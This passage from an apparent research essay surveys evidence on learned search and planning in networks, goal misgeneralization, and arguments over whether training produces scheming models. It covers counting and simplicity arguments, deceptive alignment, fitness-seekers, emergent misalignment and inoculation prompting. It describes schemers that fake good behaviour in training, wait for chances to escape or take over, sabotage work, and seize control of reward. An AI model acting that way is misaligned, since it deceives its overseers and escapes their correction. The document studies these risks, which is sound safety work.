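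The existence of look-ahead is weak evidence about inductive bias. Jenner and colleagues note that the network learned from games in which an earlier version used tree search, so its training rewarded it for predicting the results of search. Looking ahead also helps greatly in chess. The puzzles the network failed are more informative, because Sandmann and colleagues think such positions most likely never occurred in training. When they ran the search used in training on these puzzles, it put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. The training objective would therefore have favoured that move, but without such examples the network generalised its habit of safe play. The puzzles were selected because the network failed on them, so they cannot show how often heuristics override look-ahead in ordinary play.

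### Plans in Sokoban agents

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Two groups studied a recurrent agent whose design Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It runs the same three layers three times before each move. Its training is model-free, meaning the developers give it neither a model of how the game responds nor a search procedure.

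Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, these predictions traced routes across the board. The routes became more accurate when the agent had extra time before moving. To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the agent's activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as planned. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The figures in brackets are for random changes of similar size.

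| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agent's own | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| a box's | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The results of the random changes varied widely, but the agent clearly acts on these plans. The evidence that it evaluates the plans is weaker and consists mainly of examples in which it started a route, met an obstacle and switched to another route.

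*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explained much of that process by examining the weights. Certain channels in the agent's memory store planned moves, each for a single direction. The network starts path segments at boxes and targets and extends them a few squares at a time until they meet. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths compete for the same box, the more active one suppresses the other.

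Erasing the stored contents of the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference. The researchers found the same main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random seeds. The agent had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after the researchers identified the weights that extend paths and multiplied them by 1.4.

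Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, meaning learned optimizers that act in pursuit of a goal. They add that the earlier work on in-context regression did not show agentic behaviour. Their conclusion seems right about search, since the network builds alternative paths, discards some and selects among the rest. It is less clear that the network has an explicit objective. The path activations resemble a score, with positive values starting at targets and negative ones at obstacles. But the training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, and the activations do not record how long a path is. The network usually selects short paths because they connect to the target first. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The preference for short paths is therefore part of the search procedure, not of a score that the procedure maximises.

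These are the clearest examples of learned search, but they do not isolate inductive bias either. The developers chose an architecture that repeats its computation and trained it on many varied levels, where planning has an obvious advantage. Neither group compared the agent with a policy that did equally well in training without planning. Still, the results answer part of the reachability objection, because gradient descent found a search procedure without examples of search to imitate. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, which does not loop, so recurrence seems to help but not to be necessary.

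### Planning inside language models

In a language model, a plan could be a word that the model represents before writing it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires that an internal feature encode the future word at an earlier position, and that suppressing this feature change the word the model later writes. The second condition excludes features that predict the word without affecting it. If the model is planning, suppressing the feature should also change the words in between.

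English articles provide a simple test of planning, because a model that is going to answer "heart" should write "a" before it rather than "an". *What's the plan?* (2026) describes experiments on 23 language models. Researchers changed the activations near the end of a question to steer the model towards a chosen noun, then checked both the noun and the article. Steering always worked best at a middle layer. On neutral questions, instruction-tuned models responded more strongly to steering than base models, which have not had that training. The paper presents this as a sign that instruction tuning increases planning, though it could also mean that these models are easier to steer.

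Hanna and Ameisen count a representation as planning only if it affects both a future word and the words that prepare for it. According to *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026), they found that such planning increases with model size, and that even mid-sized models had circuits for planning the rhyme at the end of a couplet.

These results are causal evidence of planning one word or a few words ahead, but they fall well short of the 2019 definition because a model could retrieve a likely rhyme and fit the line to it without scoring alternatives against an objective. The training text was also full of lines that lead up to a rhyme, so planning would have reduced the model's training loss. The increase in planning with model size might reflect greater capacity or a better fit to the data, so it does not show that the prior favours planning.

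It is easier to see a model compare alternatives when the model loops. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion weights that runs a block of four layers repeatedly before producing a word. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities first spread across several answers and then concentrated on one. In 32% of cases the model later switched away from an answer it had favoured early on, and the paper reports that this backtracking improved accuracy by 34%. Replacing the wrong answers with ones that were easier to rule out shortened the exploration by 54%.

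This resembles search more than planning a rhyme does, because several candidates are present at once. But the question supplies those candidates, and their probabilities could also shift because evidence accumulates gradually, without any procedure that generates and tests options. Making the question easier shows that the process responds to difficulty, but a more direct test of an objective would be to change an internal score and see whether the choice changes.

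### Search in written reasoning

When a model reasons in writing, readers can see the candidates it considers. Whether this is evidence about inductive bias depends on how the model learned to search in writing. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) describes models trained on written records of search, including depth-first search, which follows one option as far as possible before going back to try another. Because the developers supplied the procedure, a model that reproduces it shows only that transformers can learn to search in writing.

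Training on such records doesn't guarantee that the search helps. The paper found that its backtracking models learned inefficient strategies and wrote too much, which can make their reasoning ineffective. The researchers also trained models on a mixture of 32 search strategies, and on shortened records that left out an intermediate step so that the model had to do more of the computation internally. Search may therefore contribute less to the answer than the written text suggests, and a shorter text can leave out steps that the model still performs.

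Reinforcement learning provides somewhat better evidence, because the reward can depend on the answer without specifying a method. Bush and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, which corrects itself in its written reasoning. But the reward directly favours checking and revising if they produce more correct answers, and the model had already learned from human text before reinforcement learning.

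The causal test also applies to written search. If the model's final choice depends on the text, it should change accordingly when researchers replace a rejected plan with a better one or alter the stated reason for rejecting it. Passing that test would establish that the model and its text together perform a search. Showing a bias towards search would require another experiment, using problems where direct answers and written search earn the same reward, and reinforcement learning that includes no examples of either method and no penalty for length.

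## Counting and simplicity arguments about a learned optimizer's goal

The same search can serve any goal that earns the same reward in training, so finding a planner inside a network does not reveal the network's goal. The clearest experiments on which goal training selects use small game-playing agents, but the best-known arguments are about far more capable models. In these arguments, the hypotheses are models grouped by the goal they pursue, and part of the dispute is whether to count those models as functions, programs or weight settings.

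### An agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which ends the level and earns 10 points, the only points available. In the 100,000 generated training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to a random reachable place, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

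Failure rates are hard to interpret because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, found that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small advantage may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it kept moving to the right, past the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it. This was true even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

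Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it in testing, and more randomisation helped further. The other 98% of levels reward "get the coin" and "go right" equally, so the change in behaviour came from about 2,000 levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level could find coins anywhere.

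A few exceptions are not always enough, however. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agents still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour substitutes for the intended goal that use simpler features or lead to reward more often. In another of their games, agents earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was nearly always useful. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of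 102 trials. Hubinger's classifier likewise sorted by colour rather than shape.

A single agent can have more than one such substitute. The CoinRun network has one output that chooses moves and another that estimates future reward. The estimate was high near the end wall whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the estimate was highest just before the wall. So the output that chose moves had learned "go right", while the output that estimated reward had learned something closer to "get to the wall".

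To separate a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path τ that an agent takes:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R),

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

The first explanation is that the agent is pursuing some goal R. Its likelihood is the probability that something pursuing R would take that path, averaged over possible goals weighted by a prior η(R). The second explanation is that the agent follows a fixed rule d that turns each observation into an action, and its likelihood is averaged over possible rules in the same way. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward but the first explanation fits its path better than the second. In a test on a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a memorised route that failed when the starting point moved.

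"Goal" in this sense describes behaviour. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent can fail in this way without any internal search, and that their experiments do not demonstrate internal search. But across random seeds, training consistently produced one behaviour when another would have earned the same reward.

### The strict and hazy counting arguments

The CoinRun agent's mistake was visible as soon as the coin moved. A schemer would be harder to catch, because it understands that it is in training and performs well there to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines whether training is likely to produce schemers, and argues that most of the reasons for expecting them rest on a counting argument.

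Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the period over which training pushes the model to do well. Several kinds of model would score highly. One values gold coins in the episode, as intended. Another values something that nearly always goes with them, as the CoinRun agent did. A third values the reward itself. Each of these models needs a fairly specific goal, but a schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, because almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to do well now and gain power later.

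According to the strict counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer because more of the possible high-scoring models are schemers than not. This assumes that every high-scoring model is equally likely, which Carlsmith does not accept. He compares it to guessing where Bob ate in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants matters little. Training may likewise favour one class of model over another.

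Carlsmith gives more weight to his hazy counting argument, which he describes as "unprincipled and informal". There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score highly, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think training will avoid it. Overall, he estimates about a 25% chance of scheming in a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and has been trained on varied long tasks by standard methods.

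Carlsmith also questions the assumption, shared by both arguments, that scheming is a good strategy for most long-term goals. The usual reason for a model to scheme is to stop training from changing its goal, but training might change the goal anyway. Once a model performs well regardless of its goal, the goal no longer affects its score, so other pressures such as weight decay could shift the goal.

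### The overfitting parody

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning predicts that networks never generalise. Far more functions overfit than generalise, because a function that overfits can do anything on new inputs, while one that generalises has to be fairly specific. By the counting argument, training should therefore select a function that overfits.

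They illustrate this with a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 10,000² = 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, which gives 19,999^100,000,000 functions from pairs to sums. Fixing the answers to the 992 training problems leaves 19,999^99,999,008 functions, a number with about 430 million digits. Almost none of these functions gets even half of the other problems right. By the no free lunch theorem, a function chosen at random from them would get each new sum right with probability 1/19,999, but the trained network generalised.

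Huang and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fit their data but generalised badly, so an inability to represent bad functions does not explain why networks generalise well. Belrose and Pope also point out that the counting argument predicts that wider networks generalise worse, because they can express more functions. But wider networks usually generalise better when their starting weights and step sizes are suitably scaled.

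They trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that possible outcomes should be assigned equal probability if nothing favours one over another. The rule gives different answers depending on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" makes every event 50% likely. A falling die can be in any orientation, but it almost never comes to rest on a corner, and it lands on each face equally often because people make dice to do that. By the same reasoning, nobody can infer from the number of possible goals which one training will select.

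Carlsmith replied that some rule of this kind seems unavoidable. If one of a thousand people in a town is a murderer, and we know nothing else, it would be strange to be confident that a particular resident did it. He accepts that hazy counting would have given overfitting substantial weight before anyone had trained a network, and does not think this would have been unreasonable. On his view, learning that networks do not overfit is like learning that Bob went golfing in a city with many more cinemas than golf courses, which is evidence about what Bob does for leisure but not much evidence about where he eats.

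To use the overfitting result against scheming, one would have to name a property that training prefers and schemers lack. Similar behaviour on training and test data is not obviously such a property, since a schemer pursues the same goal throughout. Simplicity might even favour schemers. The parody therefore defeats the strict counting argument, at least when that argument counts functions, but it is less effective against a modest version of the hazy counting argument.

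Belrose and Pope also object to counting goals at all. The counting argument suggests a model that stores its goal in one place and has separate machinery for achieving whatever goal is stored there. They expect training to produce a collection of rules of thumb for different contexts, and regard a goal as a label that people attach to the resulting behaviour. The CoinRun agent, with its two conflicting substitutes, fits this description fairly well.

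Even an explicit internal objective might not guide behaviour in the way the argument requires. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for N operation plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the lowest. With a very large N, they expect the system to find plans that exploit flaws in the scoring, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room and never operating, but not to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling surgery. Carlsmith replied that people do act on goals they explicitly represent, as when someone books a flight to get to New York, and that a model that reasons this way would meet a fairly demanding standard for having goals. His 25% applies only to models that pursue goals coherently, so doubting that models will do so lowers the overall probability but not the 25%.

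### Functions, programs and weight settings

Hubinger, whose talk had made a similar counting argument, agreed in an online discussion that counting functions is never valid, but said he had meant to count algorithms. His example was a set of points on a straight line. There seem to be many ways to memorise the points and only one line through them, but many programs compute that line, because a short program leaves room for any number of comments and unused instructions.

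We can make this exact by considering all programs of a fixed length, say 20,000 bits. If a program for addition takes 1,000 bits and the computer ignores the rest, the other 19,000 bits can take any values, so at least 2^(−1,000) of all programs add correctly. A program that memorises instead stores a table of answers. Each answer takes log₂ 19,999, or about 14.3 bits, so the 992 training answers take about 14,200 bits. The answers to the other problems can be anything, so they don't reduce the combined share of the memorising programs. That share is roughly 2^(−14,200), and smaller once the instructions for reading the table are counted. (The full table would need much longer programs, but the shares would stay the same.) Programs that add therefore outnumber programs that memorise by a factor of about 2^13,200, although almost every function that fits the data is a memorising one.

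So a count of programs avoids the overfitting parody. Belrose answered that it describes the wrong learner, because gradient descent adjusts a network's weights and does not search over programs. Solomonoff's prior cannot run on any real computer, and nobody had shown that conclusions about it carry over to neural networks. Hubinger replied that his argument did not depend on that prior, which he agreed is wrong in many ways. He preferred the prior closest to deep learning that people can still reason about, such as one over circuits.

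Belrose then pointed out that the Gaussian process that approximates wide random networks is a closer one, and that nobody seemed to have used it to count schemers. Hubinger welcomed that kind of count but said it is hard to connect such a low-level prior to a property like deception. Belrose's objection seems right, though limited in scope. Nobody in this exchange had measured what share of weight settings would produce a schemer, and the experiments that measured P(f) used tasks in which scheming could not arise.

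### Adding up the weight of each class

A valid count adds up the prior probability of every member of a class. If a goal that takes ℓ bits to specify has a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), the total for a class is

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ), summed over the goals in the class.

Suppose one class contains a single goal that takes 20 bits to specify, and every goal in a second class takes 35 bits. The table shows how the comparison between the classes depends on the size of the second.

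| Goals of 35 bits | Total weight | Odds against the single 20-bit goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 × 2^(−35) | loses by about 33 to 1 |
| 32,768 | 2^(−20) | equal |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 × 2^(−35) | wins by about 30 to 1 |

Both the number of goals and their lengths matter, so "there are more schemers" and "the intended goal is simple" are both incomplete arguments. A million is about 2^20, so the million 35-bit goals have the same total weight as a single goal of about 15 bits. We can think of each goal's 35 bits as 20 that identify it and 15 that all the goals share. If any of the million will do, only the 15 shared bits reduce the total weight. The 20 identifying bits don't, just like the memorising programs' answers to untested problems.

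For schemers, the shared part would include whatever makes a model care about the distant future and turn that concern into good performance in training. The useful comparison is therefore between the length of that machinery and the length of whatever makes a model pursue the intended goal. Listing more things a schemer could value does not help estimate either length.

Training performance can also change the odds. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every non-schemer-like goal. If each step of gradient descent at least halves the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and 100 steps is a small part of a large training run. But this requires the steps to favour non-schemers, which they do not if both kinds of model perform equally well.

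### Comparing aligned and deceptive models

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger compares three kinds of model that would all perform perfectly in training. He assumes that training has covered so many difficult cases that any successful model fully understands what its developers want. An internally aligned model has the training objective as its own goal. A corrigibly aligned model has a goal that points to its knowledge of the world, such as "whatever the developers want". A deceptive model has some other long-term goal and performs well so that it can pursue that goal later. Hubinger uses an analogy, which he credits to Buck Shlegeris, of three people who follow the Bible: Jesus, who shares God's values; Martin Luther, who wants to do whatever the Bible says; and Blaise Pascal, who wants to avoid hell.

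| Model | Goal the weights must specify | Extra computation when run | Change that training must make |
|---|---|---|---|
| internally aligned | the whole training objective | none | perfect the early substitutes for the objective before the model understands its training |
| corrigibly aligned | an accurate pointer to the objective | a little, to work out what the pointer refers to | correct the pointer case by case |
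| deceptive | any long-term goal | a few steps of reasoning about training | extend an early substitute into the long term |

For the simplicity comparison, Hubinger divides a model into world knowledge, an optimisation procedure, and a goal. He assumes that all three models share the same knowledge and procedure, so only the goal affects their length. A complex training objective makes the two non-deceptive models longer, but the deceptive one can have whatever long-term goal is simplest. He then compares the simplest goal in each class, arguing that this approximates the class's total weight under a simplicity prior. That approximation fails for the million 35-bit goals, because comparing only the simplest goals always selects the 20-bit one, however many 35-bit goals there are.

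A bias towards speed disfavours deceptive models because they have to work out that performing well serves their goal. Hubinger doubts that this will prevent deception, because he expects a strong speed bias to make models generalise badly. His evidence is double descent in language models trained to translate, where the smallest model that fits the data has the worst test performance. But the number of weights is only a rough measure of speed, and the peak in test error is avoidable.

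If the path training takes affects the result, we have to compare the changes needed along the way. Hubinger assumes that a model first learns rough substitutes for the objective, such as "go right", while its knowledge of the world grows. Improving a substitute brings smaller and smaller gains, so he thinks the model will probably understand its own training before the substitute is perfect. It then knows more about the objective than its behaviour reflects. Training could fix this by correcting a pointer to "what the developers want", but only slowly, since that could mean what they type, what a particular person says, or the number recorded as reward. Hubinger argues that it is easier to turn the existing substitute into a long-term goal. The model would then use everything it knows about the objective to perform well, so training would no longer push it to correct the goal.

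This may underestimate how much the model has to change. Carlsmith questions whether gradient descent could turn an ordinary model into a schemer through small steps that each improve reward. Making the model's goal slightly longer-term doesn't help until the model also works out why it should do well in training. Before the model understands its situation, long-term goals are a disadvantage whenever they lead it to give up reward in the current episode.

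David Wheaton argued that deceptive alignment is less than 1% likely by default, because a model pretrained on human text probably understands the intended goal before it has long-term goals and knows enough about its own training to scheme. Training can then direct the model towards the intended goal early, so scheming would offer no advantage. Hubinger accepts something similar when the objective is very simple, such as predicting text, but expects complex objectives to be hard to specify precisely. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how hard it is to train a model to pursue a concept it already understands.

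Hubinger's best guess is that standard training favours deception whether or not the path training takes affects which model results. He does not know how strongly, and describes the disadvantage to be overcome as some number of bits "underwater". A disadvantage of 10 bits, or odds of about 1,000 to 1 against, might be easy to reverse, while 10,000 bits might require a very different training process.

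### What a schemer must represent and compute

Schemers' simplicity advantage is smaller than it first appears, because a schemer also has to represent the training objective to perform well in training. Carlsmith therefore argues that the advantage is only the difference in complexity between directing behaviour at one concept and directing it at another, when the model already has both.

He puts rough limits on the saving. Suppose that at most 1% of a model with a trillion weights represents concepts like honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 of them. Each concept then takes at most about a million weights on average, or a millionth of the model. If the model already represents the concept and the goal only has to point to it, the goal needs even fewer weights. Fifty bits are enough to identify any one of 2^50 concepts. At one weight per bit, that is 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth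 of the model.

Whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on how training favours simplicity. If a simpler goal helps mainly by freeing weights for other uses, as Carlsmith suggests, 50 weights in a trillion hardly matter. But if each extra bit halves a model's prior probability, as Hubinger's analysis implies, a 50-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of about 10^15. The experiments on small networks do not settle this, because they measured the complexity of outputs rather than how many bits it takes to redirect a goal inside a large model.

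Simplicity arguments also imply that if training strongly favours the simplest long-term goal, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, should that happen to be the simplest one available. Carlsmith finds this implausible. One could reply that concepts used often in training become simpler to pursue, but this would also help the intended goal, which training uses more than almost anything else.

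Carlsmith weighs any saving from a simpler goal against the extra reasoning a schemer has to do. A schemer has to decide to play along and keep checking for a safe opportunity to escape or take over, while people try to trap it with false ones. If it also sabotages work in the meantime, it has to hide what it does. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can take up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to play along takes ten steps, it uses 0.1% of the available steps, while the simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the weights. He concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

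Carlsmith calls this a toy calculation, and it does compare percentages of two different resources without a way to convert between them. A model might also do the extra reasoning in parallel with other work, or decide once and keep the result in memory. The extra reasoning matters most if the model is short of sequential steps and the task needs all of them. Hubinger counts the reasoning only as computation, since the model works out what training rewards while it runs. Carlsmith thinks the reasoning may also need its own weights, which would add to the part that all schemers share.

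Belrose and Pope argue that the known inductive biases of neural networks make scheming less likely. Networks favour smooth functions, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues that it has a real chance to escape. They also think the long chains of reasoning that scheming requires would be hard for deep networks to implement, because deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones. They put the probability of schemers arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

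Experiments found this bias in small networks. It is unclear what it implies for a capable model, whose output often has to change completely when the input changes slightly, for example when the word "not" is added. Also, models that reason in writing can carry out long chains of reasoning without a deep network. These biases are reasons to lower the estimate, but they do not seem strong enough to lower it to 0.1%.

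### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model, which separates the effect of training performance from that of the prior. It treats a trained model as a set of cognitive patterns, internal processes that influence its behavior. Training strengthens some patterns and weakens others according to the results of the actions they cause. To predict which patterns will still have influence in deployment, one asks which cause actions that get them selected.

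*Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes three kinds of motivation that do well by this standard. Fitness-seekers value being selected, or something that leads directly to it, such as reward. Schemers value something they could achieve after being selected, such as long-term power. The third kind, a kludge, is a mixture of narrower motives, such as pleasing the user and writing code that passes the tests, that together happen to produce the right behaviour in training.

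All three can behave almost identically in training, so selection for behaviour narrows the candidates to these three but cannot determine which one training produces. Redwood Research uses the term "implicit priors" for everything else that affects the outcome. Which motives training produces therefore still depends on inductive bias, but with far fewer candidates.

Fitness-seekers and schemers are both simple in the sense that a single goal covers every situation. This may favor them over kludges if training strengthens patterns that are useful in many contexts. Schemers also need to track why they are seeking selection and stop when it no longer serves their goal. A model never uses that last step during training, so the circuitry for it may degrade and leave a fitness-seeker. This is a version of Carlsmith's point about extra reasoning, and it could apply even if the reasoning takes little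 time. The argument is still a conjecture, since a model might use the same reasoning for other tasks, which would preserve it.

Fitness-seekers can differ among themselves in ways that training does not reveal. Some would value the total reward in an episode. Others would value the return on each action, which many reinforcement learning methods use to decide how much to strengthen it:

G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

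Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.5, an action that brings a reward of 1 immediately has a higher return than one that brings 1.5 at the next step, although the second brings more reward in total. But language models often receive a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action then has a return equal to that reward, so training cannot distinguish the two goals. A third kind of fitness-seeker values influence in deployment and would give up reward to keep it.

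The difference matters once the model has new options. A model that values reward in the current episode might seize control of its reward as soon as it could, even if developers noticed. A model that values influence in deployment has a reason to wait, as a schemer does. A model with a kludge of narrow motives is less likely to carry out an unfamiliar plan competently, because each motive fits situations like those in training.

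The model has no numbers for the implicit priors, so it can't be used to estimate how likely each kind is. Mallen also cautions that it leaves out the effects of an AI model's own reflection, which he thinks could be the main influence on its motives. He expects motives to keep changing during deployment, particularly if AI models gain better memory and communicate more with each other, much as culture has shaped human motives beyond what evolution selected.

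## How developers change which solution training prefers

Developers usually pretrain a language model to predict a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples, such as conversations with a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, θ₀, and usually changes them only a little. Its implicit prior therefore resembles a weight penalty centred on θ₀ instead of on zero, and solutions close to what the pretrained model already represents need only small weight changes. The hypotheses in this section are weight settings near θ₀, although most of the experiments distinguish them only by behaviour.

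A small example shows how this can determine generalisation. Suppose a model's tendency to behave badly in context c is

s_c = a·g + n_c,

where g is an adjustment that affects every context and n_c affects only context c. Both start at zero. The constant a is large if pretraining has already built a mechanism for bad behaviour in general, such as a representation of a malicious character. Fine-tuning on bad code requires a·g + n_code = 1. Either adjustment could do this alone, but gradient descent on the squared error changes g and n_code in the ratio a to 1, so it ends at

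g = a/(a² + 1), n_code = 1/(a² + 1).

The tendency in every other context is then a²/(a² + 1), which is 0.9 if a = 3 and about 0.08 if a = 0.3. The fine-tuning data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from pretraining.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a spread of this kind in real models and named it emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and builds on it. Betley's group fine-tuned models on coding requests where the assistant always wrote insecure code without warning the user. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. Two control datasets had no such effect in the original tests. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same insecure code but had users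 request it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching, so the code alone does not explain the result.

Training examples can cause misalignment even if they are not harmful in themselves. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that training a model to express odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, caused some misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on answers that people had posted online to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some.

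At least two solutions fit the insecure code. The general solution behaves badly everywhere, while the narrow one does so only when writing code. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared general and narrow solutions and, according to Zhang and colleagues' summary, found the general solution much easier to achieve, by measures of efficiency and stability. These measures resemble, respectively, the efficiency that favoured the general rule in grokking and the flatness of minima that generalise well.

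This comes close to directly measuring an inductive bias in a language model, because the narrow training examples do not distinguish between the two solutions. But it measures a preference among solutions near particular pretrained models, and training from random weights might prefer a different solution. Another limitation is that "general misalignment" describes answers to questions, and a model can give bad answers on many subjects without an internal search or a long-term goal.

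Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by changing the path that training takes. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, then looked for pairs of runs in which the run with lower training loss also behaved better on other questions. The largest such difference became small as they sampled more answers, so they found no meaningful alternative. They acknowledge that the runs may all have reached the same minimum, and a narrow solution could exist that none of these schedules reaches.

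Ordinary penalties do not seem to separate the two solutions either. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that a trait's frequency inside the training domain often predicts its frequency outside it. Weight decay, and fine-tuning methods that restrict each weight change to a few directions, largely preserved this relation. They reduced the trait's spread mainly by reducing what the model learned. In the small example, a penalty on g² + n_code² likewise shrinks both adjustments but leaves their ratio at a to 1. The relation did change with the depth of the layers that fine-tuning updated, for reasons that remain unclear.

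Earlier training also influences where the bad behaviour appears. Zhang and colleagues recorded the model's internal activations on test questions before the narrow fine-tuning, and these explained 20–50% of the variation in how harmless its answers were afterwards. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports changing the model's prior through an earlier round of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model on one task without a system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) made later fine-tuning under other prompts generalise more broadly.

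### Inoculation prompting

If a training example makes bad behaviour likely because of what it implies about the model, developers can try to change the implication. Inoculation prompting does this by adding an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removing the instruction when people use the model.

In Bayesian terms, the instruction changes the likelihood. Suppose a generally malicious assistant would write insecure code with probability 0.5 and an ordinary assistant with probability 0.01. Each insecure example then favours the malicious hypothesis by 50 to 1. If the prompt asks for malicious behaviour, an ordinary assistant that follows instructions might also write insecure code with probability 0.5, and the example would favour neither hypothesis. The two probabilities have to be very close, though, because even a ratio of 1.01 per example would multiply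 to about e^60 over 6,000 independent examples.

Tan and colleagues first tested the idea on harmless traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model later answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals. When they instead added an instruction about capitals, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitalisation.

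To reduce emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training. It greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code, cheating on tests and the odd tastes, while the models kept the narrow behaviour. A prompt that described the flaw in the code also worked, but a similarly worded prompt that left the flaw out did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the examples less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model everywhere. In the small example, if the prompt already produces a tendency of 0.9, training has to add only 0.1, of which 0.09 spreads to other contexts when a = 3.

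Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently arrived at the same technique. In *Inoculation Prompting*, they tested it on cheating code, flattery, toxic replies and a misleading cue in restaurant reviews. In one experiment, every training solution was written to pass a visible test case without solving the problem. After training with two of the four inoculation prompts, a Qwen model was better at solving problems than before.

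Wichers and colleagues also found that prompts which drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to prevent it better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth, the method of choosing prompts failed because none of them drew out any cheating. Wording could matter a great deal. A prompt telling the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct became much less effective against flattery when its first word was changed from "Behave" to "Respond". Developers also have to know which behaviour they want to prevent, a serious limitation if they are worried about a motive that nobody has noticed.

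### Misalignment that returns on cue

A more basic problem is that inoculation may attach the bad behaviour to a context instead of removing it. Tan and colleagues noticed that some prompts still brought it out. Dubiński and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction and tested it with various other prompts. Innocent prompts, such as "You are a direct, honest assistant", also produced misaligned answers in this model, but not in the original model or one trained on secure code.

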